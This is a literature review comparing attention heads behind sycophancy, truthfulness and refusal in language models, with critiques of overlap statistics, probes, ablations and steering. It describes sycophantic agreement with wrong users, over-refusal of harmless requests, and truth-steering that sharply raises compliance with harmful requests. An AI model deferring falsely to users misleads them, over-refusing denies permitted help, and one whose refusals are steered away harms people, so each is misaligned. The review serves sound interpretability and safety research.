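Two studies have ranked a model's heads for both behaviors, and they reached conflicting conclusions. In Gemma-3-4B, Genadi and colleagues found that about a third of the top sycophancy heads were also top truthfulness heads, and they concluded that the two behaviors have related but largely separate mechanisms. Pandey found that the overlap was typically two-thirds across twelve models and concluded that sycophancy and judging facts share one circuit. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. In Genadi and colleagues' prompts, the user doubts an answer the model has already given, while in Pandey's, the user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right.

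### A weak link in Gemma-3-4B

Genadi and colleagues used linear probes to find the heads whose outputs best showed whether the model had abandoned a correct answer. They then steered those heads away from sycophancy, trying many combinations of head count and steering strength.

This worked much better in Llama-3.2-3B than in Gemma. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama and by about six points in Gemma. Shifting head outputs in random directions also lowered Llama's figure, to 42.7%, so about a third of its improvement may come from disturbing the heads in any direction. Random shifts slightly raised Gemma's figure. The gains carried over unevenly to other tests. Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions.

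Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along the truthful directions from Inference-Time Intervention. Its first and second answers both became more accurate, but it abandoned about the same share of its correct answers as before. Steering along the sycophancy directions reduced that share. Genadi and colleagues take this as evidence of different mechanisms. It is good evidence that the directions differ, but not that the model uses different heads.

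Their only evidence about heads is that 32% of the top 32 heads were the same for both directions. They don't report how much overlap to expect by chance. Gemma-3-4B has 272 heads, so two random lists of 32 would share just under four on average, and the observed overlap of about ten is roughly 2.7 times that. The true excess may be smaller, because the best sycophancy probes cluster in the middle layers, and if the truthfulness heads do too, the two lists would overlap more by chance.

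They also compared the two probes' weight vectors within each head. The average cosine was −0.22, with a spread of 0.12, which they describe as a mild anti-correlation between opposing or independent features. A link between the behaviors would produce a negative cosine, because the sycophancy direction points toward giving in and the truthful direction points toward true answers. If giving in were simply a kind of falsehood, the cosine would be close to −1, so −0.22 is weak evidence for a connection.

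### Truth probes that miss sycophancy

If a model represents sycophantic answers the same way as other falsehoods, a probe trained to detect falsehood should detect them too. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this using directions in the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B, so their results don't identify heads. They trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics.

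For sycophancy, the researchers recorded the model's answers to science questions, then asked again with a short biography that described the user as an expert who believed a particular answer. In the sycophantic examples, the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the matched honest examples, the user's answer matched the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

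Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but on sycophancy their AUROC was only about 0.55. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so chance is 0.5. Probes built to the designs of three earlier studies also failed on sycophancy.

A probe trained on all the domains together worked well on every one, including sycophancy, so sycophancy may not be separate from truthfulness. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that a model contains truth directions of varying generality, some common to every domain, others common to a few, and others specific to one. In their account, a probe trained only on ordinary facts finds a mixture of these directions that happens to fail on sycophancy.

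They also show why comparing probes by ordinary cosine can mislead. Their activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, so noise in the unused ones hides real agreement. They weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

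This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The −0.22 in Gemma is an ordinary cosine between probe weights, so it may understate how closely sycophancy and truthfulness align within a head. However, the error may be smaller than in the residual stream, because a head's output has far fewer dimensions.

The separation seems to grow during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 (70B) and 0.59 (8B) in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the same drop appeared only when Ying and colleagues regularized the probes more strongly.

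A direction that detects falsehood in every domain may still play little part in producing answers. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the general direction slightly reduced its preference for right answers over wrong ones (by 0.07 in log-probability), while steering along domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average. Both effects are small, but they are a reason not to treat a shared readable direction as a shared mechanism.

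### Pandey's comparison of twelve models

Pandey's single-author workshop paper from 2026 contains by far the largest comparison of the two sets of heads. In the sycophancy prompts, the user says "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?" The questions are trivia, and the answer is wrong in one set of prompts and right in the other. In a second task, the model judges whether a statement, such as a question paired with a wrong answer, is true or false. Pandey calls this "factual lying", but it is closer to truthfulness because the model is only judging the statement. The two tasks use different trivia questions.

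He ranked the heads for each task by write norm at the last token of the prompt. For seven models he also ranked heads on explicit lying, using one prompt that describes the model as a dishonest assistant and asks it to assert a wrong answer, and another that describes it as honest and asks for the truth. In each row below, random lists would share about one head.

| Model | Heads | List length | Sycophancy and true-or-false | Sycophancy and instructed lying |
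|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 (87%) | 6 (40%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 19 | 11 (58%) | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 26 | 16 (62%) | 7 (27%) |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 (75%) | 11 (34%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 (66%) | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1,024 | 32 | 23 (72%) | 20 (62%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 (74%) | 25 (74%) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,472 | 39 | 26 (67%) | – |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 (25%) |
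| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,560 | 51 | 30 (59%) | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 (67%) | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 (79%) | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 51 (71%) | 26 (36%) |

The last row is for a later version of Llama-3.1-70B, which Pandey counts separately from the twelve. Across those twelve, the shared fraction for the true-or-false task ranges from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

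A head can rank highly on the sycophancy list without contributing to deference. The ranking compares prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, whether or not the model went along with the user. It therefore selects heads whose output differs when the user's claim is false. The other list contains heads whose output differs when a statement is false, so a large overlap is not very surprising. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, suggesting that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness and not the user's opinion.

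One of Pandey's controls fits this reading. When he replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with another task that required judging an answer, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads, but it fell to 5 of 15 when the replacement task didn't require that judgment. The shared heads seem to track whether a claim is correct, which is a narrower finding than a common mechanism for sycophancy and lying.

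Sycophancy heads overlap less with the heads for instructed lying than with those for the true-or-false task in six of the seven models. In the two Gemma models, the overlap with instructed lying is 5.5 and 7.0 times chance, no higher than the four to seven times chance that Pandey found for unrelated sentiment and topic tasks. Only Qwen3-8B and Mixtral have overlaps close to their true-or-false figures. Some of the overlap could come from wording, since the dishonest prompt includes the supplied wrong answer and the honest one doesn't.

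### Connections between the shared heads

Two tasks could use the same heads in different ways, so Pandey traced the connections between heads by path patching. He measured how much patching each connection changed the output on each task, then correlated these effects across tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between sycophancy and the true-or-false task was 0.993 over 275 connections. In Phi-4, a model from a different company, correlations among the three tasks ranged from 0.988 to 0.995. Patching through the shared heads in Phi-4 restored 90% to 102% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, while patching through other heads restored almost none.

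This is the paper's best evidence that the heads do similar work on each task, and it is stronger for judging statements than for instructed lying. In Gemma-2-2B, the three-way comparison covers only the 216 connections that all three tasks share, and most of the top heads for instructed lying are not on the sycophancy list. A high correlation across the shared connections doesn't show how much of each task they account for.

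It is also unclear what the shared connections produce. Pandey found that in Gemma, one end of the shared direction makes words such as "neither" and "none" more likely, and the other end does the same for "yep", "agreed" and "yes". Both tasks end with a yes-or-no verdict, so the heads may carry a general judgment of this kind to the output.

The top shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attend to punctuation and to template words such as "correct", whether the user is right or wrong. Pandey infers that information about correctness is already present at those positions when the heads read them. If so, the heads pass on a judgment that earlier parts of the model made. By contrast, the heads that Genadi and colleagues found attend mainly to the user's doubt and the model's apology.

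### Removing the shared heads

Pandey set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model then agreed with users who were wrong 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control whether the model defers to users, not what it knows.

Removing these heads makes Gemma more sycophantic, so they normally reduce sycophancy. The heads in the pinpoint-tuning study have the opposite effect, since ablating them made the model apologize less. Calling both kinds "sycophancy heads" obscures this difference.

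The unchanged accuracy is also evidence against a shared mechanism, because removing heads that Gemma relied on to judge statements should have made it less accurate. Other heads may have compensated, or these heads may carry information about correctness that the true-or-false task doesn't need. Either way, this ablation shows that only sycophancy depends on the removed heads.

Pandey reports preserved accuracy in two more models. The Qwen2.5-32B result, a drop from 68.5% to 67.5%, is informative. The Qwen3-8B result may not be, because accuracy was 50% before and after. Guessing would give 50% on a balanced true-or-false test, so the model may have been guessing from the start.

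Qwen3-8B also responded in the opposite direction. It agreed with every wrong user before the intervention, and zeroing its 25 shared heads cut its rate of agreement by 61 percentage points. Zeroing random heads with equally large output matrices hardly changed the model's preference, so the effect was specific to the shared heads. One possible explanation is that these heads distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong, so without them the model treats both alike. Whether it then tends to agree or disagree would depend on the rest of the network.

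At 70 billion parameters, the result depends on the method used to remove the heads. Replacing the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their average output raised sycophancy by 3.5 points (confidence interval −10 to +17), an effect indistinguishable from that of replacing random heads. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of agreement also barely changed. But zeroing the shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B clearly shifted its preference toward agreeing. The heads therefore play some role at this scale, but replacing them with their average output is too mild a test to detect it.

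Pandey describes the heads as causally sufficient up to 70 billion parameters. In both 70B models, replacing the shared heads' outputs with those from the correct-user prompt restored about 13% of the difference between the prompts. Random heads restored 0.7% in one model and had a slightly negative effect in the other. The shared heads clearly contribute, but most of the difference must come from elsewhere in the model.

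In another test of sufficiency, he ablated all the attention heads and then restored a few of the shared ones. Restoring two heads returned Gemma-2-2B to its usual rate of agreement, and restoring one raised Phi-4's rate from 1% to 41%. A model with only one working attention head can hardly compare the user's answer with anything, so its agreement is weak evidence of deference. Moreover, agreement in Gemma-2-2B rose both when he removed the shared heads from an intact model and when he restored them to a model with all its attention heads ablated.

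The largest effects came from deleting the sycophancy direction from the residual stream. In Gemma-2-27B, this raised agreement with mistaken users from 10.5% to 100%, which shows that the model uses information along that direction to contradict the user. Any head or MLP could have written that information, so the result doesn't show that the shared heads did.

### How far other measurements support the overlap

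Pandey also ranked heads by activation patching in three small models. The top 15 heads for sycophancy and for the true-or-false task shared 10 in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random lists of 15 from Llama's 1,024 heads would share about 0.2 heads on average, so 3 is still roughly 14 times chance. The paper reports 2.8 times, which doesn't fit that number of heads. Still, Llama's 20% overlap is much closer to Genadi and colleagues' result than to the 66% overlap found by ranking heads by write norm in the same model.

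Noise is unlikely to explain the low figure, because Pandey used 150 pairs of prompts for Llama and only 30 for each of the other two models. The two methods agree only moderately on which heads matter, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.61. Patching heads one at a time required too much compute in models of 32 billion parameters or more, so the high overlap in those models was measured by write norm alone.

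Another check uses a sparse autoencoder to compare sycophancy and the true-or-false task with a sentiment task, judging whether film reviews were positive. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of features, many with recognizable meanings. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy and the true-or-false task shared 41 of their top 100 features. The sentiment task shared 24 with sycophancy and 32 with the true-or-false task. Two random lists would share about 0.15 on average. Pandey accepts that the shared machinery evaluates statements in general, with some emphasis on facts. These results are for features rather than heads, but they support the view that much of the overlap comes from judging itself.

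The directions that heads write for sycophancy and for the true-or-false task agree only partly. Across six models, their average cosine over the top 20 heads ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, and in five of the models at least one of those heads had a negative cosine. Pandey also compared the cosines for the whole residual stream with those from shuffled labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real cosine was 0.44, only slightly above the 95th percentile for shuffled labels, 0.38. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the gap was much wider, at 0.73 against 0.49.

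### Agreement about opinions

Pandey also ranked heads for agreement with opinions, such as "pineapple belongs on pizza". Many of the heads common to the first two lists were also on this third list: 4 in Gemma-2-2B, 23 in Qwen3-8B and 24 in Llama-3.1-70B.

He reports these three-way overlaps as 51 to 1,755 times chance across five models, but that compares them with three random lists, which would almost never share a head. The sycophancy and true-or-false lists already share 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B, and a random third list of 15 heads would include about 0.9 of those. The 4 heads on all three lists are therefore just over four times chance, about the same as for sentiment and topic. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B the same ratio is about 30, so the heads do recur in the larger models.

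The heads write opinion and factual correctness in different directions. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model tested, with cosines below 0.14 in absolute value.

A head can appear on the opinion list without driving agreement with opinions. Zeroing the heads common to all three lists made Gemma-2-2B slightly more inclined to agree, made Llama-3.3-70B agree 6.5 points less often, and had no clear effect in Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen3-8B agreed with every opinion both before and after zeroing.

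### Why the studies disagree

Pandey attributes the low overlap in Genadi and colleagues' study to prompt format. Their sycophancy examples were dialogues with a challenge, while the truthful directions came from single questions and answers. He says his own study avoids this problem by using identical templates for both tasks, but the templates in his appendix differ. One has a user asking "Am I correct?" and the other is a question about whether a statement is true or false. They are still more alike than a dialogue and a single question, so he may be right that format matters.

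Chen, Ying and colleagues provide some support for this, although they interpret their results differently. When the user stated an answer, the same early heads carried it across several formats, but when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. If this reading is right, the two studies examined different forms of sycophancy, and the low overlap for one form is weak evidence about the other.

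Pandey's explanation for the failed truth probes is less convincing. He argues that a fully trained probe picks up features specific to its own task, while a difference between two averages captures only what the tasks share. As evidence, he cites a probe he trained on sycophancy that scored 0.83 on true-or-false statements in Gemma-2-2B. But his appendix describes that probe as a logistic regression on the whole residual stream, which is the kind he says should fail. And one of the earlier probe designs that failed on sycophancy in Ying and colleagues' tests used a difference between averages.

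Other differences between the experiments could matter more. Pandey read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model gave its verdict, and about 85% of the way through the network. Ying and colleagues read them during the reply, less than halfway through the network. Pandey also tested transfer from sycophancy to true-or-false statements, whereas the 0.59 and 0.62 measure transfer in the other direction. Nobody appears to have independently tested either explanation by running both methods on the same prompts and model, and nobody seems to have independently replicated the head overlap by October 2026.

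Chen, Ying and colleagues added a control that provides the most useful later evidence. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice science questions in three versions. The first was plain. In the second, the user said that a wrong option was correct. In the third, the user gave no opinion, but the letters of two options were swapped, so the right answer moved from, say, D to B. The model's output changes in the second and third versions, but only the second involves sycophancy.

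They then patched each head's output from the plain version into the other two. In layers 17 to 31, the heads that mattered for one change also tended to matter for the other (correlation 0.85). These heads deliver whatever answer the model is about to give. In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Probes on those early heads could detect the user's wrong answer but not the correct one.

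Ablating a small set of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads. On free-form trivia questions, 8 of the top 10 early heads were the same, so these heads were not tied to option letters.

This suggests that sycophancy and correct answering share late heads that produce the answer, while sycophancy also depends on earlier heads that bring in the user's view. That would explain why Pandey finds so much overlap. He measured heads just before a verdict, and in Qwen2.5-72B the shared heads are all in the last 30 of 80 layers. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly by comparing his list for Llama-3.1-8B with the early and late heads in the instruction-tuned version of that model.

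### Is the right answer overridden late?

Pandey claims in his paper's title that models know they are wrong and agree anyway. Part of his evidence comes from applying the model's final output step to the residual stream at each layer, which roughly shows what the model would answer at that point. He compared trials in which the model resisted a wrong user with trials in which it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked in the middle layers at more than twice its final size. In Mistral-7B, it peaked at 89% above its final size, and in Llama-3.1-70B it was largest at the last layer.

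A large gap between the two kinds of trial in the middle layers suggests that the trials already differed by then. Pandey interprets a middle-layer peak as a correct judgment that later layers override. But if the model had computed the correct judgment in both kinds of trial and later layers had overridden it in only one, the gap should have started small and grown.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen, Ying and colleagues found no layer where the right answer clearly led before the sycophantic one replaced it. All the options stayed near chance until layer 16, when the user's wrong answer rose. The user's opinion had begun to affect the final token around layer 12, before any answer was readable. This looks more like a bias in how the model retrieves its answer than a late override, although the method cannot detect information not yet in a form ready for output.

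Behavioral evidence also leaves it unclear whether models agree with false claims just to please the user. Shapira and colleagues told four recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim swayed the models by a similar amount in both cases. If they were agreeing only to please the user, we would expect them to agree less when only the grader would see the answer. They may instead have treated the claim as evidence and changed their answer.

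### Training against sycophancy

If sycophancy and truthfulness share a signal, training a model to be less sycophantic might damage that signal. Pandey first looked at this in Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which share base weights but had different post-training. The older model agreed with wrong users 39% of the time, and the newer one 3.5%. The overlap between the two lists of heads changed much less, from 57 to 51 of 72. Deleting the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one.

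Pandey concludes that training masks the circuit without removing it, which misleadingly suggests that the circuit is a leftover cause of sycophancy. Deleting the direction makes both models agree more with wrong users, so the signal helps them disagree, and there is no reason to expect training against sycophancy to remove it. The larger effect in the newer model is also to be expected, because that model contradicts nearly every wrong user and its rate of disagreement can fall further.

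Two further comparisons suggest that the shared heads arise mostly in early training. In an untuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two lists already shared 7 of 15 heads, about ten times as many as expected by chance. Zephyr-7B, a chat model made from Mistral-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as its parent, yet the correlation between the two head rankings stayed at about 0.85. The heads can therefore stay the same whether sycophancy rises or falls.

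Pandey also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. Each model was trained on 1,000 pairs. The preferred reply corrected the user when the user was wrong and agreed when the user was right, so the model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. As a placebo, he repeated the training with the same prompts but chose the preferred reply at random.

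Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. A probe trained on sycophancy prompts still worked about as well as before on true-or-false statements. Its AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. Under the placebo training, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.002.

The experiment shows that a model can become much less sycophantic while keeping a readable signal common to both tasks. We can't tell from it whether the same heads still carry that signal, because Pandey measured probe transfer in the residual stream and did not report new lists of heads. The strength of the signal also depends on the layer. The 0.674 for Gemma comes from layer 14, while the 0.83 in his earlier transfer test came from layer 22.

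He reports that the two behaviors became more closely linked after training. Deleting the sycophancy direction from Mistral increased the difference between its responses to true and false statements by 11% before training, but reduced it by 18% afterward. In the trained Gemma, the deletion reduced the difference by 54%, but he gives no figure from before training, so only the Mistral result shows a change. If the same change occurs in other models, training that makes a model less sycophantic could also make its factual judgments more vulnerable to later interventions on sycophancy.

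## Do refusal heads coincide with truthfulness or sycophancy heads?

No published study appears to have used one method to rank a model's heads for refusing harmful requests and for truthfulness or sycophancy, then counted how many heads the rankings share. The two closest studies seem to contradict each other. Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, found that correcting a false premise and deciding whether to decline a request depend on almost entirely different heads. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, report a "notable overlap" between the heads behind false answers and the heads behind refusal. They also found that steering a model toward truth made it comply with more harmful requests.

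### Three tasks in Llama-2-13B-Chat

Xiao and colleagues chose three tasks that Llama-2-13B-Chat performed poorly on. In the first, the user's question rests on a false premise, such as that the sun rises in the west, and the model should correct it. In the second, the user asks for a one-word choice between two options, such as capitalism and socialism, and the model should decline. In the third, the user asks a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and the model should answer.

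None of these tasks tests refusal of harmful requests. Declining to state a preference is neutrality, and refusing to explain how to stop a computer program is a mistake, usually called over-refusal. The false-premise task involves both truthfulness and sycophancy, because the model has to contradict the user's false claim.

Xiao and colleagues used path patching to find the heads for each task, as Chen and colleagues did for sycophancy. They paired each prompt with a version that differs as little as possible but should get the opposite response. For example, they replaced the false premise with the true one, or "kill" with "stop". For preferences, they removed the instruction to answer in one word, which makes the model more likely to stay neutral. They scored each head by how much patching it changed the logit (the raw score before the softmax) of the expected next token, as a share of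 the original logit. They averaged this over only ten pairs, so one pair with an original logit near zero could dominate the result. They kept the top 50 heads for each task.

### How many heads the tasks share

The false-premise list shared two of its 50 heads (4%) with each of the other lists, and the preference and over-refusal lists shared seven (14%). Llama-2-13B has 1,600 heads (40 layers of 40), so two random lists of 50 would share $50^2/1{,}600$, or about 1.6 heads, on average. They would share two or more about 47% of the time and seven or more about 0.07% of the time. The false-premise list's overlap with the others is therefore close to chance, while the overlap between the preference and over-refusal lists is about 4.5 times what chance predicts.

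The seven shared heads may still be weaker evidence than this suggests. If both lists lay within the same half of the layers, random lists from those layers would share about three heads on average, and would share seven or more about 3% of the time. Pandey also found that sycophancy and unrelated tasks such as sentiment shared four to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, although he ranked heads by write norm. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the preference and over-refusal tasks share heads because both involve deciding whether to refuse. This is plausible, but the shared heads could also be general-purpose ones.

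They made lists for five more tasks. One, which they call robustness, is declining requests the model cannot fulfill, such as finding someone's latest tweet. The table converts their percentages into numbers of heads.

| Heads shared, out of 50 | False premises | Impossible requests | Preferences | Over-refusal | Sycophancy | Stereotypes | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible requests | 3 | | | | | | |
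| Preferences | 2 | 3 | | | | | |
| Over-refusal | 2 | 4 | 7 | | | | |
| Sycophancy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | | | |
| Stereotypes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | | |
| Math | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The 28 pairs share two heads on average, barely more than chance. Sycophancy shares three heads with over-refusal. This doesn't suggest a special link between sycophancy and refusal, because random lists would share three or more heads about 20% of the time, and sycophancy also shares three with step-by-step reasoning. Sycophancy and false premises share only one head, even though both tasks involve a mistaken user.

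The discussion in the paper's appendix does not quite match this table. It lists over-refusal, false premises and step-by-step reasoning as the tasks that overlap by more than 10%. In the table, only preferences and over-refusal overlap by more than 10%, and math and step-by-step reasoning overlap by exactly 10%.

Xiao and colleagues also ran path patching for harmfulness and plotted the result, but they left it out of the overlap table. Counting how many of the harmfulness heads also appear on the sycophancy and false-premise lists would come closer to answering this section's question than anything they published.

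Noise could explain some of the low overlap. Each list is based on ten pairs of prompts, so a second list for the same task might look quite different, and the paper doesn't report this comparison. The lists for math and step-by-step reasoning share only five heads, even though the tasks are closely related. If two lists made this way can share at most about five heads, an overlap of three or four is less negligible than it seems.

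The choice of method matters even more. When Xiao and colleagues selected heads by how well a classifier could identify the task from their outputs, the overlap between the heads for false premises and those for the other tasks rose from 4% to more than 30%. For lists of 50, that is at least 16 heads, or about ten times chance. Many of these heads attended to the first token of the prompt or to subjects and objects. Their outputs seem to differ between almost any two sets of prompts.

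Head 27 in layer 18 appears in the paper's examples for both false premises and preferences, but its output differs between the two tasks. The researchers multiplied that output by the unembedding matrix to see which words it promotes. After they steered the head on a false premise about alcohol, its top words included "contradiction" and "false". After they steered it on a choice between healthcare systems, they included "A" and "B". The two tasks seem to share this head but use different output directions. However, the steering pushed the head toward a different target for each task, so some of the difference comes from the intervention.

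### Steering the selected heads

If the tasks really use separate heads, an engineer should be able to improve all three at once. Xiao and colleagues tested this by recording each selected head's output on the same question followed by the start of two opposite answers, such as an apology and an explanation. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each set of outputs, then mapped the head's output from the unwanted distribution to the wanted one while the model ran:

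$$x' = \Sigma_{+}^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{-}^{-1/2}\,(x - \mu_{-}) + \mu_{+}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of each distribution. Inference-Time Intervention adds the same vector every time, whereas this method also changes the spread of the outputs. The researchers preferred it because the main direction of variation accounted for less than 30% of the variance in most heads they examined. Steering along main directions did about 10% worse on preferences.

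They compared this with an earlier technique that steers whole layers. To control all three tasks at once with that technique, they averaged the tasks' directions.

| Steering method | False premises corrected | Preferences declined | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 10.8% | 67.0% |
| Selected heads, one task at a time | 89.5% | 62.5% | 96.0% |
| Selected heads, all three tasks | 86.1% | 53.8% | 88.5% |
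| Whole layers, one task at a time | 90.4% | 39.2% | 95.0% |
| Whole layers, all three tasks | 72.6% | 5.0% | 61.0% |

Steering the selected heads worked nearly as well for three tasks together as for one at a time, though it lowered scores on each of two general tests by about two percentage points. Steering whole layers for all three tasks gave worse results than not steering. But that comparison favors the head method, because one task calls for more refusals and another for fewer, so averaging their directions would probably cancel much of each, whichever heads were involved. A better comparison would apply a separate direction for each task, perhaps in different layers.

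Joint steering did worse than separate steering by 8.8 points on preferences, 7.5 on over-refusal and 3.4 on false premises. The larger drops on preferences and over-refusal are consistent with interference through shared heads, since those two tasks share seven. But the pattern did not hold in other models. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, joint steering did slightly better than separate steering on all three tasks, and in Qwen2-72B-Instruct it did worse on preferences but about the same on the other two. The paper gives no overlap figures for either model.

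A control with random heads casts doubt on the false-premise list. Steering random heads barely affected preferences or over-refusal, so those two lists seem specific. But it raised the rate at which the model corrected false premises from 76.6% to 84.7%. Steering the selected heads in the same test gave 85.2%, which is one more question out of 209. Xiao and colleagues write that choosing heads at random had almost no effect, but that isn't true for this task. If steering almost any 50 heads works about as well, the small overlap between the false-premise list and the others is weak evidence that truthfulness and refusal use different heads.

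The heads on the over-refusal list look more like parts of a refusal mechanism. The unsteered model refused to answer a question about a slang term from the LGBTQ community. Two heads in layers 13 and 14 promoted words such as "gender" and "bias", and a head in layer 19 promoted "sorry". After steering, the layer 19 head promoted "yes". This is consistent with earlier heads flagging a sensitive topic and a later head starting the apology, although the researchers did not trace a path between them.

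Steering these heads left refusal of harmful requests mostly intact. On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, the model's safety score was 99.4% before steering, 97.3% after steering against over-refusal, and 98.3% after steering for all three tasks. The researchers attribute this to the training pairs, which differ in trigger words such as "kill" and not in whether the request is harmful. The heads might serve both over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests, with this steering removing only their response to trigger words, or refusal of harmful requests might depend on other heads. So one can't safely use the list of over-refusal heads as a list of heads involved in refusing harmful requests.

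### Raising truthfulness at the cost of refusal

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how two methods for making models more truthful affect responses to harmful requests. The methods were Inference-Time Intervention and TruthX, which learns a truthful direction with an autoencoder. Both made Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful on TruthfulQA, but they also made it comply with more harmful requests from AdvBench and StrongReject, a similar set.

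They repeated the test with Inference-Time Intervention on three Llama-2 chat models. The steered models gave unsafe replies to between 9% and 26% of AdvBench requests and between 8% and 24% of StrongReject requests. The team reported no unsteered baselines for these models, but Xiao and colleagues provide a rough one for the 13-billion-parameter model, which they scored as safe on 99.4% of AdvBench. If the two teams judged replies in comparable ways, Inference-Time Intervention raised that model's unsafe share from under 1% to about 9%.

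Mahmoud and colleagues next tested whether a single direction could produce the same trade-off. They trained a rank-one LoRA module, a very small add-on to the MLPs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to make the model answer TruthfulQA questions incorrectly. The module's output can only vary along a single line, so reversing that output should steer the model toward truth. The table shows the results as the strength of the reversed output increases.

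| Strength toward truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At strengths 1 and 2, little changed on either measure. Every substantial gain in accuracy came with a collapse in refusal. Strong steering may also damage the model more generally, since some of its harmful replies begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited", as if the steering had disrupted the opening of a refusal. The table doesn't include a control that steers in a random direction at the same strength. Steering toward false answers lowered accuracy to 10.7% and unsafe AdvBench replies to 0.2%, which is consistent with a real link between truthfulness and refusal.

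The drop in refusals of harmful requests is a little surprising, because LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" more often when Li and colleagues steered it more strongly toward truth. The same method may therefore make a model decline more trivia questions while refusing fewer harmful requests, although nobody seems to have shown both effects in one model. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish whether a model knows enough to answer from whether it should refuse for safety. They traced "I don't know" replies in ten models to a small set of heads and MLPs, typically about 5% of the total.

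### Do the false-answer heads really overlap with refusal heads?

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for "hallucination heads", meaning heads that support false answers. They removed or weakened each head's output over the answer tokens and measured how much this lowered the log-probability of a wrong answer compared with a right one:

$$C_h = \big[\log P(y^{\text{wrong}}) - \log P_{\setminus h}(y^{\text{wrong}})\big] - \big[\log P(y^{\text{right}}) - \log P_{\setminus h}(y^{\text{right}})\big]$$

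$P_{\setminus h}$ is the probability with head $h$ ablated. A positive score means the head promotes the wrong answer more than the right one. They used 800 examples from TruthfulQA. To find refusal heads, they applied the same method to harmful requests, replacing the two answers with a refusal and a harmful reply. Unlike Ships, this score is signed, so it distinguishes heads that promote refusal from heads that work against it.

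They claim a notable overlap but don't report how many heads are shared, how long the lists are, or how much overlap to expect by chance. They ablated the "top 20 overlapping heads", so the lists shared at least 20. But Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, and two random lists of 143 would share about 20 on average. If they counted every head with a positive score, each list could easily contain several hundred.

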